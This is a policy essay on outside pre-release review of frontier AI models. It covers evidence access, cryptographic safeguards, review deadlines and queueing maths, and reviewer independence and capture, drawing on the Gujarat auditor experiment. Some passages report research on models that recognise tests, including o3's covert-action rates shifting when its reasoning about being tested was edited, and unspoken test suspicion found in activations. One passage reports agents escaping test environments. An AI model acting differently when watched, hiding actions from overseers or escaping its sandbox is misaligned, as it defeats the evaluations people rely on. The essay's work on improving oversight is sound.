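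The earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of them unsafe, allows a rough comparison of the benefit and the security risk. If deeper access raised the chance of catching an unsafe model from 10% to 60%, the reviewer would stop ten more of them. The access would be worth its risk if leaks from all 1,000 reviews did less harm than those ten models would have done. One leak of a dangerous model's weights could cancel much of the benefit, whereas a leaked launch date would hardly matter.

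### How sure a reviewer can be

Reviewers need more than access to a model, since the danger may lie in how the company uses or guards it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier developers.
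- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still less on trust as they examine the company's systems, procedures and risks.
- At AAL-4, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

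Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for both technical and organizational reasons. A reviewer can therefore catch mistakes, wishful thinking and some careless omissions, but cannot be sure of catching a company that sets out to lie. A veto could still work under those conditions if lying to the reviewer carried a heavy penalty, but the review would not prove that the company had disclosed everything.

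Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have some stake in a larger role for auditors. But they are candid about what auditors cannot yet do. They want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks.

### Why Apollo wants to look inside the model

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognize them and behave better than usual.

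Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from the people overseeing it. Removing passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer who could read only the model's normal output would have seen the 13.2% rate but not the 24.2% rate. Outsiders cannot run this experiment with ordinary access, because it requires changing the reasoning while the model is working.

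Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic searched the activations of its Mythos Preview model for signs that the model suspected a test, and found unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated suspicion. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo therefore asks for activations by default wherever a reviewer can reasonably suspect that a model recognizes tests or hides its abilities. It also proposes that outside reviewers get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used, unless the company can show that the reviewers don't need it. This rule seems sensible because the company would find it hard to argue that a method is essential for its own staff but unnecessary for everyone else.

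Apollo does this kind of testing itself and would benefit from the access it recommends. Activations can also be hard to interpret, and a detector meant to find suspicion may be picking up something else. These are reasons to treat such results as one piece of evidence, but they don't weaken the finding that o3 behaved differently when researchers changed its reasoning about being tested.

### Working on the company's premises

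A developer can reduce leaks by having reviewers use its computers in its offices, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, access to only the files a person needs, and reading rooms for documents that nobody may copy. The developer can also log which files each reviewer opens. Setting this up takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate it.

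The company can use the same record of files opened to work out what the reviewers suspect. If a reviewer opens every file about a failed safety test, managers can prepare their answer before anyone asks a question. It would be better if a security team outside the chain of command held the record and opened it only to investigate a possible leak.

Reviewers also need vetting and good habits. METR (2026) checks the backgrounds of new staff, gives them mock interviews to practise deflecting sensitive questions, and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its outputs. Staff should also avoid putting sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and betting on prediction markets where they may have inside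 knowledge.

For work on weapons or state hackers, reviewers may also need government security clearances, which let them compare a model's abilities with classified information about real attackers. But getting clearance can take months, and requiring it can exclude foreign experts, so it makes more sense to require it for only a few members of the team.

### Confidentiality with exceptions

A confidentiality agreement should protect secrets without preventing the reviewer from reporting danger. At a minimum, the reviewer should have the right to disclose redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on them, as METR does at Anthropic. The agreement should also let the reviewer give a named government body evidence of a serious, urgent danger, and answer lawful demands from courts and legislatures. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but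 a reviewer is not the developer's employee, so the agreement itself needs to protect the reviewer.

Confidentiality limits public debate even when it works. Under METR's policy, staff must base any comments about developers only on public information. This avoids accidental hints, but some of the best-informed people outside the companies must then leave out much of what they know when they join a public debate.

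### Cryptography and sealed hardware

The simplest cryptographic safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash. A reviewer could record the hash of the model it tested. An embedded evaluator could later confirm that the company had released the same model, and neither would need to take the weights anywhere.

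More ambitious methods would let a developer and a reviewer work together without showing each other their secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer could load a model, the reviewer could load a test, and the enclave would release only the score. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given hash had earned a given score.

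Charnock and colleagues think both methods probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. The methods can show that a calculation was correct, but not that a test run inside an enclave was a good test.

Brundage and colleagues suggest another approach, in which an AI system summarizes or analyses material too sensitive for the reviewers to read. The choice of system would be important, because if the developer supplied it, the reviewers would be relying on the company's own model to assess the company's safety.

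### The reviewer's own secrets

Keeping tests secret from the developer is hard when reviewers work on its computers. Running an ordinary test reveals its prompts to the developer, because they go to the developer's servers.

Until enclaves are practical, the developer could promise not to log prompts during certain sessions, and an embedded evaluator could check the settings. Reviewers should still assume that a test may have leaked and replace it after an important decision. They could prepare tests and draft findings on their own systems, and keep the company's confidential material on the company's systems. Given METR's experience in 2026, they would need to guard both carefully.

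### METR's redacted evidence

Anthropic gave METR exceptionally deep access for a November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the access included internal figures on the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

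Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same, and faster progress everywhere is one of the dangers METR was studying. In its October announcement, Anthropic had said it could not publicly share some information, such as details about computing and training. It saw evaluators as a solution, since they could study the evidence and publish their reasoning.

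The same explanation would also work for hiding an embarrassing figure, and readers cannot tell the difference. METR could at least share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, because the science of losing control of AI has no settled methods yet. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied, but METR had no such rules to apply. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several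 plausible interpretations, so another careful team might have read the same files differently.

Outsiders could still check some of the work. They could assess whether METR's reasoning supported its published estimates, and wait to see whether Anthropic's next public models improved as quickly as METR's estimate implied. But Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no general acceleration. The trend became clear only with the internal models. Readers also couldn't check METR's conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind it.

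Redactions don't always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. A company can describe how it monitors its AI agents without explaining how it trains them, but the evidence about faster research comes close to revealing how to achieve it.

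More people could see the full evidence even if the public could not. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the investigation, and he suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could also study the evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. This would involve few extra people and address Cotra's objection better than another summary from METR.

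### A sample access plan

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that has broken into hardened systems in the company's own tests, and a six-person outside team holds a veto. The decision requires AL3, but most members of the team can do their work without the most sensitive material.

| Evidence | Who sees it | Where | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and written reasoning, with and without its refusals | All six reviewers | Company computers on an isolated network | What kinds of attack it managed, and how often |
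| Activations, fine-tuning and tools that reduce the model's suspicion of tests | Two specialists | An interface run by the company, which keeps the weights | Whether the model behaved worse when it did not suspect a test |
| Design of the safeguards and known ways around them | Two cyber specialists with clearances | A reading room, with no copies | The share of attacks that the safeguards stopped |
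| Records of incidents during internal use | Three reviewers | Company computers | The number of incidents and how serious they were |
| Training methods and computing figures | One reviewer, and only if a finding depends on them | The reading room | Whether they affected the conclusion |
| The reviewers' secret tests | Reviewers only | The reviewers' own systems, then sessions that the company does not record | A description once the tests are no longer in use |

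Before testing starts, the reviewers record the model's hash. If the company later changes the weights, the reviewers decide whether the change is small enough for AL1 or whether they must repeat part of the work. Their accounts close when the review ends, and their notes on confidential material stay with the company in encrypted storage that neither side can open alone.

The company can propose redactions to the public report but has to give a reason for each. If the reviewers object to one, a cleared expert whom both sides chose in advance reads the passage and decides within a few days. The expert can allow a redaction that protects a training method or an attack technique, but not one that only spares the company embarrassment. Commercial redactions expire after a year unless the company shows that the information is still sensitive. Instructions for an attack can stay secret for as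 long as they would work.

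## Setting deadlines for outside review

Even with full access, an outside reviewer needs time to test a model. Developers object that a company may be about to replace the model by the time a careful reviewer has finished. How serious this problem is depends on how long reviews take, how often developers release new models and what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline.

### How long reviewers have had

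So far, reviewers have mostly worked within whatever time the developer offered. Access to unreleased models has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these periods, plus two later entries for Claude Mythos 5.1.

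| Model | Released | Reviewer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
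| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks. METR may have had that long with GPT-5, since its access began four weeks before release, but no other reviewer in the table did. UK AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic declined to let it test the model before release (Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

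A short review can support only a modest conclusion. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. METR did assess Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model quotes its findings. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It called the assessment preliminary and said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, which a reviewer with a veto would have to do.

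Adequate reviews may also be taking longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of those abilities on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied most on what its staff noticed while using the model for their own work. This evidence takes time to gather, and Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence about the model's alignment was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, which staff had used for longer.

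### How often models arrive

Anthropic launched at least seven models between 5 February and 1 September 2026, one of them for selected partners only. Opus 4.6 was the first and Fable 5.1 the last. Between them, Anthropic launched Fable 5, Opus 5, which Willison (2026) dates to 24 July, and three models that *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists as recent in June: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The system card for Fable 5 alone runs to 319 pages.

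A 30-day review would not necessarily make Anthropic release fewer models. If there were enough reviewers for reviews to overlap, models would come out as often as before, but customers would get each one 30 days later. That delay is a real disadvantage, especially for a developer whose rivals face no review, but a much smaller one than losing every second model.

### One team or two

Even a review team with enough time for a year's models may keep some waiting, because releases come irregularly and the team cannot save idle days in a quiet month for a busy one. Suppose developers submit 12 models a year, and each takes one team 30 days to review. The reviews would fill 360 of the team's 365 days. No model would have to wait if they arrived at equal intervals, but some would if several arrived in the same month.

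If models arrive at random and every review takes the same time, the long-run average wait before a review starts is ρS / (2(1 − ρ)), where S is the length of a review and ρ is the share of the team's time that reviews take up. If each review takes 30 days and reviews take up 360 of the team's 365 days a year, the average wait is 1,080 days, or nearly three years.

A backlog that long would take many decades to build up. If the team starts with no backlog, a model submitted after one year waits about two and a half months on average, and a model submitted after ten years waits nearly eight months. Even after the shorter wait, the developer might already have a newer model.

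| Arrangement | Share of time each team is busy | Long-run average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| One team, 12 models a year, 30 days each | 99% | 3 years |
| One team, 10 models a year, 30 days each | 82% | 10 weeks |
| One team, 12 models a year, 20 days each | 66% | 19 days |
| Two teams, 12 models a year, 30 days each | 49% | 5 days |

Adding a second team cuts the wait to about five days, or about ten if some reviews take much longer than others. Each team would then be idle about half the time, so a legislator looking for savings might well conclude that one team was enough. Shortening the reviews also reduces the wait a great deal, provided reviewers still find the same problems.

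### What happens when the deadline passes

If the default is to hold the model until the reviewer approves it, a staff shortage becomes a temporary ban. The developer can do everything right and still wait months because other companies submitted their models first. An administration that disliked AI, or one company, could also block releases by leaving jobs at the agency unfilled.

If models are released by default when the deadline passes, a shortage of reviewers exposes the public to models that have not been fully reviewed. If the single team has 30 days from the day each model arrives, and two models arrive ten days apart, the team spends 30 days on the first and has only ten left for the second. With random arrivals, 37% of the models would get a full review and 28% would get less than ten days. A second team would raise the share with a full review to 74%. Developers could also submit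 several models at once, knowing that the team could not examine them all.

OpenAI's plan for a federal evaluation would allow a model to be released automatically if the agency doesn't finish evaluating it by the deadline. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a close reading of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers, but argues that a model should not be released just because the regulator is busy. Khan would either match the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension.

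De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press in August, argues for a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons. She is responding to the June executive order, which set up a review of up to 30 days but does not define when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. The government had still not published its framework by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so a developer outside the process could not have looked up these details.

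Khan worries that a reviewer may be too weak to finish its review, while De Mooy worries that a government may have enough power to refuse to end one. Even so, De Mooy's list of permitted outcomes includes a limited delay while the reviewer gathers more evidence, which is similar to Khan's extension.

The best default when a reviewer misses its deadline depends partly on who controls the reviewer's budget. If the developer pays for the review, holding the model until the review is finished gives the developer a reason to fund enough staff, while allowing release would reward it for funding too few. If the government pays, allowing release gives the government a reason to fund enough staff, while holding the model would reward it for funding too few. A government agency could therefore have 30 days and one extension of perhaps 15, after which the developer could release the model unless a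 named official ordered a restriction with written reasons.

Publishing a model's weights should be an exception. It can't be undone, so it makes more sense to hold the model back even if the delay is the agency's fault.

Under either default, the 30-day review period should start only when the developer has handed over the agreed evidence, and it should pause while the developer owes the reviewer an answer. Otherwise the developer could use up the 30 days by replying slowly. The reviewer should have to make its main requests in the first week, so that it cannot keep extending the review with new questions.

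### Ways to save time

Much of an outside review can happen before the model is finished. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that developers would ideally assess some dangers before or during training. Outsiders could use that time to build tests, examine the planned safeguards and try early versions of the model. By launch, they would mainly need to check what had changed since the last version they tested. But the final weeks of training can change a model's behaviour considerably, so a good result on an early version should not count as approval of the final one.

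A reviewer could also approve a developer's testing process and then check only that each new model had gone through it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois' Senate Bill 315 already requires yearly outside audits of large developers, although these audits cover compliance with the law and do not approve any model. Approving a process saves the most time when models resemble one another. But a process can become outdated within months, as Anthropic's automated tests did. The approval should therefore lapse if a model reaches the maximum score on an important test or does something the process was supposed to prevent.

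Small updates need less review than new models. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, which would spare developers a full review for every minor fix. But small changes can add up to a large one, so the reviewer should compare each version with the last one that had a full review. How people use a model matters too. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works continuously could create new dangers even if the underlying model has not changed.

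A reviewer needs a power that takes effect within hours to respond to sudden alarms. A 72-hour hold, like the one ARI proposes for the government, would be long enough for some simple but important checks, such as testing whether weaker models can do the same thing. The hold should end automatically, and the reviewer should need new evidence to impose another, because repeated holds could otherwise become a ban.

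### What a delay costs

While outside review delays a model's release, people who would have used it to find a software flaw, analyse medical data or write a program must use an older one. The drawback of delay is clearest in cybersecurity, where the model could help a hospital repair its systems, though it could also help a criminal break into them.

Developers have found a way to reduce the harm from delaying a release. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April but gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. OpenAI planned to give defenders beyond the first testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Delaying the public release this way may make people safer, because defenders get time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. A reviewer could likewise allow defenders early access while still examining the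 wider release.

Someone then has to choose who gets access first, and the US government wanted that role with GPT-5.6. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organizations had early access under the government's process by August, with no published criteria. She expects researchers and smaller firms to be left out because they have no standing to negotiate. A small hospital may need help with security more than a large bank, but it is less likely to know whom to ask. Limited access also does little for people who want to use the model for something other than security.

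Withdrawing a model is usually more disruptive than delaying its release for the same number of days. Universities, banks and health systems build their own services on frontier models, and De Mooy points out that Anthropic's customers learned in June that the government could switch off an important supplier without warning. Nobody outside the company depends on an unreleased model, which is a good reason to do as much of the review as possible before release, even though some evidence will always arrive later.

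### Starting before employees use the model

A review that begins shortly before public release is too late for some dangers. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily research and engineering before its launch. The company's August risk report also described two internal models that it did not plan to release, so a deadline tied to a launch would never have triggered a review of them.

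*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that agents escaped their test environments and reached outside systems before those environments had received meaningful independent scrutiny. Even OpenAI, which wants developers to keep the release decision, writes that evaluations triggered by a release may not give governments enough information. It proposes periodic outside assessments that also cover highly capable models used internally.

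For models that a company intends to release, the outside review could start before most employees get access. At OpenAI, Astra-class models that pass the alignment evaluation now go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available to staff as coding agents. An outside reviewer could work during that period and decide whether wider internal use was safe. A second, shorter review could then cover the public version and its safeguards. The company would learn of serious problems earlier, and the review might not delay the public launch if staff were going to spend a month using the model anyway.

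Models without a launch date need reviews at fixed times. In its pilot with four developers, METR examined the most capable internal models that each company had between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not a release was near. A similar review every three months would cover models that a company never meant to sell. It would still miss a model that the company trained and used between two reviews, so the company should also have to notify the reviewer whenever a new model is more capable than the last one reviewed.

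## Finding competent reviewers and keeping them independent

A review with enough time and access can still fail if the reviewers cannot tell whether a model is safe or have reasons not to report what they find. These failures usually look different from outside, because unskilled reviewers pass some dangerous models and block some safe ones, while reviewers who want to please the developer err mostly in its favour. The remedies can conflict. Hiring people who recently built frontier models is the quickest way to gain skill, but those people may still have friends, shares and job prospects at the companies they review.

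### What reviewers can afford

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million. Sexton considers this too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. UK AISI has more resources, and in 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of Britain's public supercomputers. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website.

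Developers have much larger budgets than reviewers. In eleven months, Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion, enough to fund CAISI at its present size for more than 34,000 years. Reviewers need far less, because testing a model takes much less computing than training one. But they still have to run the model many thousands of times, and METR relies on free use of developers' models for much of its work.

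By a rough estimate, adequate staffing would be affordable. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and each review takes six people 30 days. Those 30 reviews a year would keep two and a half teams constantly busy. Because releases come at irregular intervals, five teams, or 30 people, would be safer. If each reviewer cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $30 million, which is twice CAISI's budget but very little for any of the developers.

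Finding those 30 people may be harder than paying them. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limited the group's hiring to some degree, especially because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a developer can usually offer them more money, more computing power and earlier access to new models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators who lack some of the necessary skills subcontract or form consortia. That would help a group like METR hire a biologist for a few weeks, but it wouldn't increase the number of experts.

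### How far experts agree

Even well-paid experts disagree about safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimated that a human would match them 77% of the time. Choosing between proposals is different from deciding whether to release a model, so these results are only a loose guide. Still, they suggest that one qualified reviewer's opinion is a weak basis for a veto, and that AI models cannot yet make up for a shortage of reviewers.

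A panel might do better than a single reviewer. If each member independently has a 77% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right about 87% of the time, and a majority of five about 92%. But members with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel gains accuracy by including people from different backgrounds, even if a few know less about frontier models.

Cotra points to a more basic problem. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. More money for reviewers would help develop better methods, but until those exist, a competent reviewer may often have to report that the evidence is inconclusive.

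The developer's own experts know the model better than outside reviewers do, but they face the same uncertainty, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave the decision to them. Outside reviewers' main advantage is that they have less to gain from a favourable answer, and the case for outside review is much weaker if they lose that advantage.

### How reviewers lose their independence

A reviewer is captured when it drifts towards serving those it reviews, which can happen without bribery. It may soften one sentence in a report to keep a good working relationship, then choose an easier test next time, and believe that both decisions were reasonable.

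Payment is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees could lose its next contract if it gives a harsh verdict. METR accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. An earlier post by elizabethbarnes described a less strict policy, under which METR was open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

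Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. Apollo charges the companies it evaluates but rules out payment that depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest must recuse themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, can take money from developers and their employees under its *Independence and Transparency Policy* if it publishes the proportions. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as donations without conditions. Even an unconditional gift can come from someone with a stake in the findings, since a donor whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares would lose money if an unfavorable evaluation lowered the share price. Publishing the proportions at least lets readers take this into account.

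The developer usually also chooses the evaluator. A company that dislikes one evaluator's methods can invite another, and evaluators know this even when the company isn't paying them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

Job moves are a subtler influence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Groups completing its checklist state whether their evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. He points out that METR disclosed, for its November assessment of Anthropic, that one of the evaluators was discussing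 a job with the company. The checklist question about simultaneous employment would not have revealed this, because METR could correctly answer "No".

Medicine and science have stricter rules. According to Bak-Coleman, the journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. The disadvantage is that someone who waits a year before reviewing models will have missed about six releases from each leading developer.

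American heart associations let experts with a relevant financial tie join the discussion of a treatment but not vote on recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar compromise, a reviewer who had recently left OpenAI could explain how its training works to the team reviewing an OpenAI model, but others would decide whether to approve it.

The same heart associations also count ties to a company's competitors. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not forbid a competitor from controlling them. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, OpenAI would risk an overly harsh review, or one that gave a rival useful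 information.

Social ties are the hardest to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shared a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people being audited, would normally have to withdraw.

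*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. The movement has funded a lot of work on AI risk. These ties could bias a reviewer either way. People who worry about catastrophe may judge a model more strictly, but may also give too much credit to a developer whose staff share their worries.

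Links between evaluators also matter, because a second opinion is worth less if it comes from a close colleague of the first reviewer. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and that similar names recur across the forum's members.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to protect auditors from capture comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

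The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
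- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the engineers.

The engineers also took readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. They found that the old system had largely failed. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%.

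Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate improvement. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close factories that greatly exceeded the limits.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They had the same training and equipment under both, but reported more truthfully under the new rules. Their false reports therefore came from their incentives rather than a lack of skill, and better training alone would probably have changed very little.

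The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the factories in the new system got all of them together. Copying only the cheapest one, such as the fixed fee, might not produce the same result.

### Applying the lesson to Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles Gujarat's old system in that Anthropic both chose the evaluator and pays it. The company has acknowledged the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but says it will pay Accenture directly because neither source exists yet.

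According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share alone comes to $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's budget. This spending could greatly increase the number of competent evaluators. But Accenture will want to earn back its investment by selling evaluations, and Anthropic is its first client of this kind. A reputation for honesty would help Accenture win other clients, but it might not if they also thought the firm was difficult to work with.

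On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter with a stricter standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture, which uses Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code more than any other customer, appears to fail this condition.

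Anthropic has also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. This could introduce two of the features tested in Gujarat, but whether it worked would depend on who did the rating and assigning, and how. If developers did the rating, evaluators would have a new reason to please them. It would be better to base ratings on repeating a sample of each evaluator's tests and checking how closely the results agreed. A body that developers don't control would also have to make the assignments, because developers could otherwise favour lenient evaluators.

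Anthropic could pay the same $200 million a year into a common fund, which could cover the 30 reviewers in the earlier estimate more than six times over. Other developers could contribute in proportion to their revenue, and no developer could reduce a particular evaluator's pay.

Under its funding policy, METR takes no fee from developers. But Anthropic still chose METR, gives it free use of its models and controls its access to the evidence. No second team routinely repeats METR's work. Of the Gujarat reforms to payment, assignment and re-checking, METR has dealt only with payment, and it could not arrange the other two on its own.

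The reforms are also harder to copy in frontier AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor assigned at random might never see the same one again, whereas an AI evaluator will soon meet each developer again. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from picking its favourite evaluator, but evaluators would have more reason to stay on good terms with all the developers.

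Re-checking works well for a measurement, such as the amount of soot in a chimney or the share of attacks that a safeguard stopped. It works less well for a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because honest experts often disagree. The direction of those disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose a second team repeats 20 reviews and disagrees with five of them. If honest disagreements are equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five original reviews were more favourable to the developer is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Such a result would justify a closer look, though it would not prove capture.

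The Gujarat regulator could also act on an honest report. More truthful evaluations of AI models might change little if no one had the power or the will to act on them.

### Whether evaluators end up serving the companies

Some people who worry about AI think evaluation groups do more harm than good. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that testing a model for dangerous abilities makes sense only if a law stops companies from releasing models that have them. Without such a law, it says, evaluators give developers free testing and good publicity, and the developers give up almost nothing in return.

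The essay also objects that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. Companies carry on unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, when the writer thinks they should have to show that their work is safe. The evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and the writer reports hearing from insiders that they could not criticize developers publicly without losing it. These insiders are anonymous, so readers cannot check the claim, but METR has acknowledged a milder version of the same pressure.

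Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that some relevant laws exist, including the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require evaluations once someone has worked out how to do them. If METR and similar groups did not exist, a government that wanted a veto would have to develop the methods and recruit the staff from scratch. Another reader defended job moves between companies and evaluators, saying they are unavoidable where expertise is scarce, as they are between Wall Street and its regulators. This reader preferred to judge evaluators by what they did.

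On that test, METR's record is better than the essay implies, because a fully captured evaluator would have had no reason to publish criticism like METR's response to the February risk report. But the essay is right that criticism has rarely forced a company to act, and the finding that led to Fable 5's removal from the market came from Amazon, not an evaluator.

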